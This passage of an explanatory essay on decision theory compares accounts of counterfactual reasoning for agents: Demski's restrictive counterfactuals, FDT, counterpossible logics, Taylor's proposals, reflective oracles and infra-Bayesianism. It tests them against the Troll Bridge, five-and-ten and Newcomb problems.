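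The opposite view is the inferential theory, which Demski sees as the main idea behind EDT. It holds that an agent should reason about the consequences of an action as it would about any new information. If the agent has probabilities, it updates them on the supposition that it takes the action. If it works with proofs, it adds "I take this action" to its axioms and sees what follows. Any account of how to learn from information therefore gives a version of EDT. But nearly every version fails on the bridge, because an agent that has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up" and then adds "I cross" must conclude that the bridge blows up.

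Demski's position, which he calls restrictive, lies between these two. It keeps the permissive theory's separate counterfactuals but adds enough constraints to make them approach the conditional expectations as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. The constraints mustn't force the counterfactual and conditional expectations to be equal at every moment, and a proof of B → A mustn't by itself establish C(A|B). Otherwise, a proof that crossing is disastrous would again keep the agent off the bridge.

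In the comments, Demski explains why he thinks the two expectations will converge. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing keep disagreeing, it can learn something by crossing, so it will keep crossing if it cares enough about the future and isn't afraid of an irreversible disaster. Each time it crosses, the axiom ties the counterfactual to what happened, and the conditional expectation comes to reflect the same results. This sketch is plausible, but it assumes that the agent sees some value in the experiment, which an agent certain of both the disaster and its own counterfactuals would not.

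### A belief that experience can't correct

Demski tests the permissive theory on a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The small box always holds 1, and the large box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent considers two hypotheses about what each choice would bring. On the causal hypothesis, the contents of the large box don't depend on the choice, so with p as the agent's probability of one-boxing,

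C(U | one box) = 10p and C(U | both boxes) = 1 + 10p.

On the logical hypothesis, the prediction changes with the choice, so the values are 10 and 1 whatever p is.

| Probability of one-boxing | Causal hypothesis: one box | Causal hypothesis: both boxes | Logical hypothesis: one box | Logical hypothesis: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| ½ | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

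When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses agree about that action, so it learns nothing from the result. An agent that mostly believes the causal hypothesis will nearly always be sure of taking both boxes. It can be unsure only if something else, such as the value of learning something it might use in later rounds, makes the two choices look about equally good.

In the middle row, though, the agent seems to have a chance to learn. It will get 10 if it takes one box and 1 if it takes both, so the logical hypothesis is right about whichever action the agent takes, and the causal hypothesis is wrong by 5. If the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, we might expect traders who believe the logical hypothesis to get rich.

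Demski argues that they don't. Suppose the causal hypothesis sets the prices at 5 for a claim on what one-boxing would pay and 6 for a claim on what two-boxing would pay. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the claim on one-boxing and sells the claim on two-boxing. The agent takes one box and wins 10, so the claim on one-boxing rises to 10 and the trader gains 5. But the win also shows that the large box was full. On the causal hypothesis, taking both boxes would therefore have paid 11, so the claim on two-boxing rises from 6 to 11 and the trader loses 5.

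If the agent takes both boxes instead, the trader gains 5 on the claim for two-boxing, which falls to 1, and loses 5 on the claim for one-boxing, which falls to 0. Demski left it open whether such traders must lose money or can at least break even. With these prices, a trader who bets equal amounts on the two claims breaks even, whatever p is. So the trader can avoid a loss, but never gets rich enough to change the market's prices.

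The agent can then believe forever that taking both boxes would have paid 11, because it didn't take both in that round and can't go back to try. In later rounds, taking both boxes always pays 1, but on the causal hypothesis this is only because the large box was empty in those rounds.

A commenter doubted that the causal traders are safe. If no observation ever settles a claim, its price depends on what other traders will pay, and a causal trader who had to sell to a logical one would get very little. Demski answered that he had tried and failed to show that the causal hypothesis would lose out, but hadn't proved that it survives. His argument assumes that the causal traders are rich enough to control the price.

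Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as perfectly reasonable, because the agent might think that the predictor rewards it for one-boxing as an experiment but wouldn't reward it for one-boxing to get the prize. An agent that believes the causal hypothesis never one-boxes to get the prize, so it can't find out whether that's true. Demski agrees that nobody could learn the truth in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning method that ignores the ordinary explanation forever. He calls it irrational to keep thinking that one-boxing pays less when it has always paid more.

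A causal decision theorist would see nothing wrong here, since the large box was full and the agent would have got 11. The example shows that experience can't remove the gap between the two expectations, but Demski still needs the betting argument to show that the gap is a mistake.

### Contracts that refund the buyer

He suggests replacing claims about what would have happened with bets that the market cancels if the agent does something else. In the Newcomb example, a trader who believes the logical hypothesis again buys at 5 and sells at 6. Whether the agent takes one box or both, this trader gains 5 on the bet about that action, and the other bet is void. The causal traders lose 5 either way and eventually run out of money.

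The conditional bets that Garrabrant's rich trader used work like this, but they don't get the agent across the bridge. They consist of ordinary shares, whose prices respond to proofs. If PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, those prices imply that the probability of an explosion given crossing is 1, so the agent doesn't cross.

Demski therefore wants a contract that can't be split into parts. The buyer pays q and gets 1 if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, nothing if the agent crosses safely, and q back if the agent stays. A trader who has seen a proof that crossing leads to an explosion can still buy the contract, but profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. The proof alone therefore doesn't have to change the price, and the agent can keep expecting a safe crossing. In the Löbian argument, an agent that crosses might do so because the contracts favour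 crossing, so PA again can't conclude that something has gone wrong.

This means giving up the ratio formula, which defines P(A | B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose the agent gives crossing a probability of 0.99, and PA has refuted "the agent crosses safely". The formula then gives 0.99/0.99 = 1 as the probability of an explosion given crossing, but the contract might still cost 0.01. Many philosophers reject the formula as a definition because it divides by zero when P(B) is zero, but as far as Demski knows, they all accept its answer when P(B) is positive. He calls his own departure "a radical rejection of the ratio formula".

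Refunds also bring back the chicken rule, because a contract on an action that never happens never pays anyone, so its price means little. The rule helped cause the original problem, but Demski thinks it is harmless here because the agent has another possible reason to cross. He believed somebody had already worked out such contracts for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct them. The earlier version probably did respond to proofs. In the comments, he admits the idea "sounds like a huge hack".

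*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) discusses a further difficulty known as the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposed form of government in which betting markets choose policies. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. The government then doesn't adopt it, and the bettor gets the money back without anyone testing the prediction. Garrabrant described the same trick in 2017, in the example of the rich trader who keeps an agent taking the $5.

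Contracts that ignore proofs are more exposed to this trick than ordinary conditional bets. Eisenstat's solution to the simple five-and-ten problem relies on a proof that the $10 bill is worth $10. If the contracts ignore proofs, the rich trader can keep the price wrong despite that proof. The refund protects the agent from a bad proof about the bridge, but it also stops a good proof about the $10 from helping. The agent then has to learn the value of the $10 by taking it, either through exploration or because it thinks the experiment is worthwhile.

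### Can a counterfactual have the probability of a conditional?

Demski sometimes treats a counterfactual as a sentence and sometimes as a number. The sentence is "if B were true, A would be true", which has its own probability. The number is the probability that A would have if B were true. Only the sentence can appear inside longer sentences. When a commenter asked which he meant, Demski said that he hadn't distinguished them sharply. He was fond of Stalnaker's thesis that the probability of "if A, then B" is P(B | A).

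The thesis fits the way people talk. Schultheis gives an example in *Counterfactual Probability*. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, and we ask how likely it is to be a diamond if it is red. The answer seems to be one half, which is the proportion of red cards that are diamonds.

Lewis showed in 1976 that the thesis can't hold in general. Write A > B for "if A, then B" and ¬B for "not B". Demski gives a short version of the argument, which assumes that A is compatible with both B and ¬B:

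1. By the laws of probability, P(A > B) = P(A > B | B) · P(B) + P(A > B | ¬B) · P(¬B).
2. The thesis should still hold after someone learns B. B is then certain whether or not A is true, so P(A > B | B) = 1.
3. It should also hold after someone learns ¬B. B then has probability 0, so P(A > B | ¬B) = 0.
4. Substituting these values into line 1 gives P(A > B) = P(B). By the thesis, P(B | A) = P(B).

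So A can never be evidence for or against B. The card has a ¼ chance of being a diamond before anyone knows its colour and a ½ chance given that it is red, but the thesis would require these to be equal. Results of this kind are called triviality results because the thesis holds only in trivial cases.

Schultheis proves a similar result for counterfactuals. Skyrms suggested that our confidence in "if A had happened, B would have happened" should equal the chance of B given A, as things stood shortly beforehand, or our best estimate of that chance. By this rule, someone who leaves a coin unflipped and knows that it is fair should be 50% confident that it would have landed heads if flipped. If they became certain that it would have, they would also have to be certain that the chance of heads was 1, and if they became certain that it wouldn't have, that the chance was 0. So before learning either,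 they must give a 50% probability to the chance having been 1, although they know it was one half.

Both arguments apply the rule again after somebody learns something new. Schultheis avoids them by holding that what a conditional means is relative to a body of information. In an example of Gibbard's, Pete is playing poker against Stone. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete, so Zack can truly say, "If Pete called, he won." Jack has seen both hands and knows Pete's is worse, so he can truly say, "If Pete called, he lost." Each sentence is true relative to the speaker's information. If the conditional and the probabilities must be relative to the same information, then learning B changes what "if A, then B" means, and lines 2 and 3 of Lewis's argument no longer follow. Andrew Bacon has shown that a thesis very close to this one is consistent. Schultheis is optimistic that the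 counterfactual version is consistent too, but doesn't give a full proof.

The restrictive theory is weaker than Stalnaker's thesis because it allows the two expectations to differ in hypothetical states of belief, and Lewis's argument works only if they agree in those states. But an agent keeps learning, so many of those states will later become real. Schultheis's solution would also be awkward for a logical inductor, because traders hold shares in a sentence from one day to the next, and the meaning of a counterfactual sentence would change as the agent learned. A refundable contract avoids this problem because it isn't a share in any sentence. Demski says that equating the probability of a counterfactual sentence with a counterfactual probability is "possibly deranged".

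He also thinks that philosophers such as Stalnaker are mainly studying how people talk. "If it had rained, we would not have come" expresses a conditional probability from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know that the speakers came. In Schultheis's similar account, a counterfactual holds fixed only part of what we know. Demski doubts that this directly helps an agent to choose. An agent at the bridge would still have to know which knowledge to set aside.

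### Where would the counterfactuals come from?

The most serious objection to the proposal, raised by a commenter, is that it lists what counterfactuals should achieve without explaining how an agent would compute them. An agent that never stops believing that crossing is worth +10 would do well on this bridge, but that does not explain how to reason counterfactually. The commenter wanted a method that makes the decision to cross depend only on how likely the agent thinks PA is to be consistent.

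Demski replied that an agent that has often crossed safely should learn to expect +10 from crossing, and shouldn't expect −10 when that has never happened. This requirement is reasonable, but the commenter had asked what mechanism would satisfy it.

The commenter also argued that any such mechanism could bring the problem back. Suppose the agent derives its counterfactuals in a system X, separate from PA, and crosses only if X gives crossing a better result than staying. The troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X can reason about its own proofs as PA can, the old argument works with X in place of PA. Suppose X proves that crossing would give −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Then X must also have proved that crossing would give a better result, so X is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, X therefore proves that crossing would give −10, and the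 agent stays.

Keeping the counterfactuals in a separate system therefore isn't enough. X also has to lack some ability that PA has. But the commenter said that if we knew which ability to remove, we could remove it from the agent's ordinary logic and wouldn't need two systems.

Demski answers that X should be extremely weak. On the subjective theory, very few rules govern counterfactuals, and counterfactuals can violate logic. He wants most of the agent to respect logic, but he wants logic to have less influence on its choice of action. The commenter finds it more natural that whatever follows from a counterfactual supposition should also hold under that supposition, and a system that allows this starts to look like PA again.

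Demski agreed that this was a serious concern, because an agent could acquire a strong logic by learning. A market of traders that begins with no logic has no apparent trouble with the bridge, but the trouble returns if the market comes to believe something like PA strongly enough. He thinks the same could happen in his own proposal if the wrong traders start out with most of the money. He said he was only making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to let an agent cross, not ruling out the failure.

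This result is weaker than the proposal seemed to promise. The original problem was disturbing because the agent refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. Under the restrictive theory, whether it crosses would depend on those beliefs. That would be an improvement, but an agent with unlucky starting beliefs would still refuse to cross and would have no argument showing that this was a mistake.

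The commenter also argued that if we can't identify a bad inference in the Löbian proof, an agent that learns to reason as we do should learn to accept the proof. Demski's candidate is the step from "the agent doesn't both cross and survive" to "if it crossed, it wouldn't survive". That step is valid for the material conditional of ordinary logic, and he thinks the mistake is to treat that conditional as a counterfactual. But a good theory would need a rule for when an agent may take the step, since refusing to take it would often be foolish. For example, an agent that has proved that a bridge can't carry its weight should be able to conclude, without trying it, that it would fall if it crossed.

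### Statements since 2021

When Demski published the proposal, he described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out. He later said he should have put this more modestly. In the post, he says that he hadn't constructed a working version, and he lists the results he would like to see. Proving that the permissive theory's agents learn well would probably require assuming that no action leads to an irreversible disaster and that the agent faces no problems like Newcomb's. Demski hopes the restrictive theory could do without the second assumption.

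Readers asked in the comments whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. One thought they had a fairly simple theory in which, with a little exploration, the agent would cross the bridge and its counterfactual and conditional expectations would match, but the theory did not explain learning.

*FixDT* takes a different approach but doesn't supply the missing construction. Its agent has no separate list of actions. Instead, parts of the world, such as a robot's motor, respond to what the agent predicts about them, and the agent picks the best of the predictions that would come true if it made them. To choose well, it has to learn what would happen if it predicted something else, which is again a counterfactual.

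Demski gives reasons to doubt that they can. Suppose either of two predictions, one good and one bad, would come true if the agent made it, and the agent gives some weight to a false hypothesis that pulls every prediction halfway towards the bad one. With enough weight, this hypothesis makes the agent settle on the bad prediction. The false hypothesis then gives the same forecast as the true one, so no observation counts against it. This resembles the failure in the repeated Newcomb's problem, where the causal hypothesis also survives because its errors concern what the agent didn't do. Demski says these are only grounds for pessimism and he hasn't proved the approach can't work.

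In his 2021 list, Demski also asked whether an agent with restrictive counterfactuals would want to keep them. An agent's properties "tile" if the agent preserves them when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Demski suspected that permissive agents tile badly, because one that expected to face Newcomb's problem would have a good reason to change how it decides. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for expected utility maximizers, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

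A reader's comment from January 2026, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, includes a survey of researchers' positions that the AI model Claude compiled. It quotes Demski's 2021 statement, "I have not yet concretely constructed any way out." The comment gives no later construction, but Demski didn't write it, so it is only weak evidence about what he thinks now.

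## What other accounts of untaken actions are there, and how do they treat the bridge?

Demski proposes properties that counterfactuals should have, but doesn't specify how an agent would compute them. Other researchers have started with a procedure for working out what an untaken action would lead to. For each procedure, we can ask whether an agent that uses it takes the $10, whether it crosses the bridge, whether its counterfactual expectations match its conditional ones, and what it does in Newcomb's problem. The designers usually had only one or two of these problems in mind, so some of the answers below come from applying their definitions to a new case, and others are unknown.

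### Changing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the fact that two good calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two calculators "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows, a different answer would have led to a different note. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

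An agent that follows FDT has a set of probabilities and a graph. The nodes of the graph stand for physical events and for the outputs of mathematical functions, including the agent's own decision function. To evaluate an action, the agent does the following:

1. It cuts the arrows that lead into the node for its decision function.
2. It sets that node to the action.
3. It recomputes everything downstream, including the choices of any copies and the forecasts of any predictor with a model of the agent.
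4. It leaves everything else alone.

CDT performs the same surgery on the node for the physical act, so it leaves the copies and forecasts unchanged.

With a correct graph, an FDT agent takes the $10, because setting the node to "take the $10" yields 10 and setting it to "take the $5" yields 5. It also avoids the cosmic-ray trap, in which an EDT agent keeps rejecting the better option because taking it would be a sign of damage. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the options are $1 and $100, and if a ray reverses the agent's choice, the agent must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An FDT agent values taking the $100 at almost exactly $100, so it takes it.

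FDT's expectations therefore don't always match conditional expectations. Once the agent reliably takes the $100, it takes the $1 only when a ray hits it. Its conditional expectation for the $1 is then −$999, but its counterfactual expectation is about $1. Demski's bookmaker could win very little from this gap, because the agent almost never takes the $1. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the conditional, causal and functional expectations all agree when the action causes everything correlated with it except the agent's decision function.

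In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box, even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the $1,000,000. In the transparent version, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing both full. The agent therefore asks what its function should return when it sees both boxes full. Returning "one box" gives an expected payoff of about $990,000, and returning "both" gives at most $11,000, much as with an opaque box. Given what the agent has already seen, however, its conditional expectations are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both.

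Many people think that taking only the large box gives up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes nearly always find the large one empty.

Whether an FDT agent crosses the bridge depends on its graph. An inconsistent PA would make a proof-based agent cross, so the graph could have an arrow from PA's consistency to the agent's output. The surgery cuts that arrow and leaves PA as likely to be consistent as before, so crossing is worth nearly +10 and the agent crosses. If the agent instead draws its graph from what it can prove, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion might add an arrow from the output to PA's consistency. The agent would then stay, and the Löbian argument could start again. Yudkowsky and Soares want the imagined world to respect logic and mathematics apart from the changed output, which seems to favour keeping the theorem and staying.

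### Drawing the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering logical dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Pearl showed how to infer causal dependencies from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical ones. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, says that a full version of the theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

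Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is difficult. The agent has to recognise its own algorithm in the physical world, even if a copy is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It also has to recognise systems that depend only partly on its algorithm. Suppose the agent plays their Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copies its move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The right graph gives the opponent's move two causes, the agent's algorithm and a random event. The agent then expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the graph showed only exact copies, the agent would treat the opponent's move as independent of its own and defect.

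Even if the graph includes every algorithm, the agent needs to know how a change to one affects the others. A program that calls the agent's code clearly changes with it, but it is less clear what should happen to a program that contains no reference to the agent and tends to give the same answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that asking "What if I used a different decision function?" instead of "What if my function returned something else?" doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the forecast to match the imagined choice, the agent has to imagine the predictor behaving as if that function had returned something else, which was the original problem.

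### Reasoning from an impossible premise

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. That reasoning would still seem right if somebody proved that P and NP differ. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so no conclusion is better supported than any other.

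Soares and Fallenstein's method, which searches for proofs from the best outcome downwards, avoids this difficulty when an agent runs it on itself. The agent takes the $10, and it takes one box against a perfect predictor, because it gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any action. But it stays off the bridge, as Demski found for the similar agent that Stuart described. The method also needs a provable outcome, so it doesn't work when the agent is only fairly confident of the consequences.

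Logicians have tried to say which counterpossibles are true. On the standard theory of Stalnaker and Lewis, all of them are. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false.

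Theories that allow false counterpossibles usually add impossible worlds where the laws of logic can fail. Huang and Wen think this gives up too much of logic. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can still say "If gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal" and keep reasoning in classical logic. Their system therefore has normal worlds, where classical logic holds even if gold has atomic number 50, and anti-logical worlds, where a sentence and its negation can both be true.

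In Huang and Wen's system, "If A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the worlds that a selection function picks for A. If A is logically possible, the function picks only normal worlds, so whatever follows from A by logic is true in them. Huang and Wen prove that their rules derive exactly the valid sentences, and that a program can always decide whether a sentence is valid.

How this applies to the bridge depends on what counts as logic. Suppose PA's theorems count, and an agent has a proof in PA that crossing gives −10. PA doesn't prove that the agent stays, so "the agent crosses" is still logically possible. The selection function then picks normal worlds where the agent crosses. The theorem holds in those worlds, so the bridge blows up.

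PA's theorems could instead be necessary truths of a weaker kind, like the fact that gold has atomic number 79. The agent may then set the theorem aside and imagine a safe crossing. But the same freedom would let it set aside the arithmetic that makes the $10 worth more than the $5. The selection function has to determine which truths to keep, and the logic puts few limits on it. The system would also need probabilities before it could recommend a choice.

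Wolfgang Schwarz has questioned whether probabilities make sense under an impossible supposition. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, A and "not A" each get probability 1, although the two probabilities should add to 1. Kocurek answers in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this confuses two meanings of "not". The agent's "not" can have an unusual meaning under the supposition, while the theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary one. The probabilities still obey the usual laws in the theorist's language, so the agent can calculate an expected utility.

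This removes a technical obstacle, but it doesn't tell the agent which unusual meaning to try. Kocurek says the choice among accounts of counterpossibles is open. AI systems might learn by trial which logical graphs bring them the most utility. But at the bridge, an agent can discover the benefits of a graph that favours crossing only if it is willing to act on that graph.

### Does the agent have to suppose something impossible?

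Kocurek also argues that most people who follow FDT wouldn't need counterpossibles. Suppose a card has the number 7 on it. "7 is even" couldn't have been true, but "the number on the card is even" could have been, because the card might have had a different number. In the same way, "my decision algorithm returns one box" could be true in some worlds and false in others if I might have had a different algorithm. The supposition is impossible only if I hold fixed which algorithm is mine. People seldom know which algorithm they have, though Kocurek allows that someone might find out from brain scans or years of therapy.

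Programs that can read their own source code are the main exception, and they are the agents that have trouble with the bridge. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has suggested two ways for such programs to avoid impossible suppositions.

One account does without counterfactuals. The agent works out what necessarily follows from each action, using the "if" of ordinary logic, and takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. On this view there is no further fact about what an untaken action would have led to. Taylor thinks such an agent probably needs the chicken rule, and accepts that the bridge is then a problem for it. Slepnev's proof shows that an agent with the rule takes the $10, and takes one box against a perfect predictor.

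Another of Demski's objections concerns agents that choose a plan before they observe anything. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving some money, and a 10% chance of doing a happy dance if it does. In ordinary logic, "if I get money, I dance" is true whenever the agent gets no money. Its probability is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, of which only 0.05 comes from cases where the agent gets money. Conditional on the plan to dance, the agent's chance of getting money falls from 50% to about 9%. An agent that reasoned this way would avoid planning to dance, as if the plan made the money less likely. Taylor replied that the agent should decide whether to dance after it has seen the money. That solves the problem for agents that decide after observing, but not for those that plan in advance.

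Taylor also suggests letting the agent's source code vary with its policy. When the agent considers an action its code would never take, it imagines having different code. Its programmers must then have had some reason to write that code instead, and the differences trace back to something like a different random event or different starting conditions. The imagined world contains no contradiction, so the agent can reason about it freely.

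This avoids the spurious proof about the $10. The proof starts from the agent's actual code and shows that this code takes the $5. An agent that imagines taking the $10 also imagines having different code, so the proof doesn't apply and the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the choice by reading the agent's code, then imagining a different choice also means imagining that the predictor read different code, so the agent takes one box.

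Demski objects that the imagined worlds may be too different from the real one. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that the left path always gives a reward of 10 and the right path gives 5. A world where its code makes it go right despite this experience may be a strange world with strange rewards. If going right gives a reward of 100 in many such worlds, the agent will go right.

He has a rough argument that this could happen again and again. For each number N, imagine a version of the agent with an exception in its code that makes it go right if, after at least N rounds, it has gone right in no more than 1/N of them. Suppose one in ten of these versions is in a world with very high rewards. Then the first such version probably appears by about N = 10. Once the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that version would go right, so the real agent copies it. The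 real agent therefore can't learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

Taylor answered that it is easier to imagine that the program wasn't maximizing its reward than that it was and still picked the worse path. She expects the approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat a choice as evidence about what sort of agent made it. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to hold.

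Taylor says the result on the bridge depends on how the agent imagines its other code. It could imagine its present code with an added line that makes it cross in this one case. That would be a stupid reason to cross, and a troll could punish it. She doesn't regard the theory as worked out, but she prefers it because logical counterfactuals describe contradictory worlds, which she considers an obstacle in principle.

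Taylor has also modelled the choice between the two bills in linear logic, where a premise can be used only once. One rule turns the starting position into $5 and another turns it into $10. Both are available, but applying either uses up the starting position. The rules therefore give the result of taking each bill without supposing that the agent did something it didn't do. Applying this to the bridge would still require deciding whether the rule for crossing leads to +10 or −10.

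### Replacing proofs with an oracle

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so another approach is to have agents predict each other without proofs. They can instead use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program returns 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle.

The oracle sometimes answers at random, which avoids a contradiction when a program queries it about whether the program will return 1 and then does the opposite. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it returns 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

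An agent can use the oracle to compare what the world program returns for each action. With the two bills, the program returns 10 and 5, so the agent takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can use the oracle to forecast the agent's action. Putting a different action into the world program doesn't change that forecast, so the agent takes both boxes. Its expectations therefore don't always match the conditional ones.

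The ordinary oracle answers questions about what programs do and doesn't deal with proofs, so the troll has no proof system to check for consistency. One author says that their design, if extended to include the bridge, would refuse to cross.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism was developed for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, discussed it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered coin toss lands heads" allows any distribution over the even-numbered tosses. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

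In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a simple version of this rule takes both boxes. If the agent allows for either forecast, the worst result is $0 for one box and $1,000 for both. Kosoy and her co-author Alex Appel get a different answer by assigning an infinite reward to any outcome in which the forecast is wrong:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ |
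| Take both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 |

The worst results are now $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. The agent never receives the infinite rewards. They only keep mistakes that the predictor doesn't make from counting as the worst case.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can learn the value of each bill by taking it. Kosoy told Demski that learning is possible if there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. One simple case has a finite number of hypotheses and a series of episodes, with nothing carried over between them. The agent can then treat the hypotheses like slot machines and use a standard algorithm to learn which one gives the most reward.

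It is harder to say whether an infra-Bayesian agent's expectations match the conditional ones. Kosoy said that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be read as a joint belief about observations and actions, as in EDT. But a set of distributions generally gives a range of conditional expectations for an action, and the agent uses the lowest.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic, so Demski doesn't see how to pose a real Troll Bridge problem for it. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of necessity and provability, but didn't know what would result.

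An agent that plans for the worst case can also stay off the bridge without any Löbian argument. If its set of probability distributions includes one on which PA is certainly inconsistent, the worst result of crossing is −10. Such an agent would be extremely cautious, and a narrower hypothesis would let it cross.

Kosoy's related proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, treats computations as part of the environment, so the agent can be unsure of their results and learn which ones to trust. This is one way logical proofs might affect the agent's beliefs again. If the agent came to trust a computation that searches for proofs in PA, it might also come to believe the proof about the bridge.

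### Agents that don't act on every proof

The commenter who suggested that an agent should stop thinking before finding the Löbian proof also sketched how this might work. The agent follows EDT but has an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it considers every so often. It stops if its conditional expectation is higher for stopping than for continuing.

Demski objected that this assumes the agent can already apply reasoning exactly as far as it helps. He calls that ability logical updatelessness, and nobody knows how to build it. It is also unknown whether a careful version would cross the bridge, or whether it would also give up useful proofs, such as the one about the $10.

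*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) describes a more definite method. In its version of the problem, a safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5, and the troll punishes exploration. The agent uses a market like a logical inductor, with one extra trader called the enforcer. The enforcer starts with a lot of money and buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price is below 51 cents. It buys more as the price falls and would run out of money at 50.5 cents. While it has money left, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses.

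The method also limits how many shares a trader can move based on its budget. A small trader with a proof of an explosion therefore can't outbid the enforcer, as it could in an ordinary logical inductor, so the agent would keep crossing even if such a proof appeared. PA then can't show that a proof of the explosion would make the explosion happen, so the Löbian argument fails.

With this limit, the market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that kept increasing its bets on proved sentences could make unlimited money from it. But the post argues that every good property proved in the original logical induction paper still holds, because the traders used in those proofs already keep their bets within bounds.

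The enforcer also has to avoid going broke. Other traders can sell it shares for at most 51 cents each, and a share pays a dollar whenever the agent crosses safely. Since explosions happen only when the agent explores, the sellers lose money on average. The post conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a gambler with bad odds will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent. It calls the result extremely likely.

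It also assumes that news about past crossings arrives without bias. If the agent heard about explosions quickly and about safe crossings only much later, the enforcer could run out of money before the news of safe crossings arrived. Seeing the result of each crossing immediately would be enough to prevent this.

If both assumptions hold, a large enough starting budget can bring the probability that the agent always crosses, except when it explores, as close to 1 as desired. The post calls the method "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true solution will not use exploration. One weakness is that the designer must know in advance that crossing is good and choose an enforcer that favours it. An enforcer with the opposite aim could keep buying shares in an explosion. If the agent then crossed only when exploring, the bridge would blow up each time and the shares would pay out.

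With the limit on bets, Garrabrant's argument also holds again. A rich trader can keep an agent taking the $5, because small traders can't outbid that trader either. Exploration is still enough to prevent this.

In the table below, "proved" means the answer follows from the account's definitions or from a proof, "argued" means someone has given reasons short of a proof, and "unknown" means the account doesn't yet settle it.

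| Account | Takes the $10? | Crosses the bridge? | Matches the conditionals? | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory, given a correct graph | Yes (proved) | Depends on the graph (unknown) | Not always (proved) | One box (proved) |
| Proof search from the best outcome down | Yes (proved) | No (proved) | Yes, for actions that PA doesn't rule out (proved) | One box, with a perfect predictor (proved) |
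| Stratified logic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No counterfactuals, with the chicken rule | Yes (proved) | No (proved) | Yes, for actions that PA doesn't rule out (proved) | One box, with a perfect predictor (proved) |
| Source code that varies with the policy | Yes (argued, but Demski doubts it) | Depends on the imagined code (unknown) | Probably close (argued) | One box, if the predictor reads the code (argued) |
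| Linear logic | Yes (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflective oracle, putting in each action | Yes (proved) | No, in an extended version (argued) | Not always (proved) | Both boxes (proved) |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, if there are no traps (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | One box, with infinite rewards for wrong forecasts (proved) |
| Stopping or discarding a proof | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
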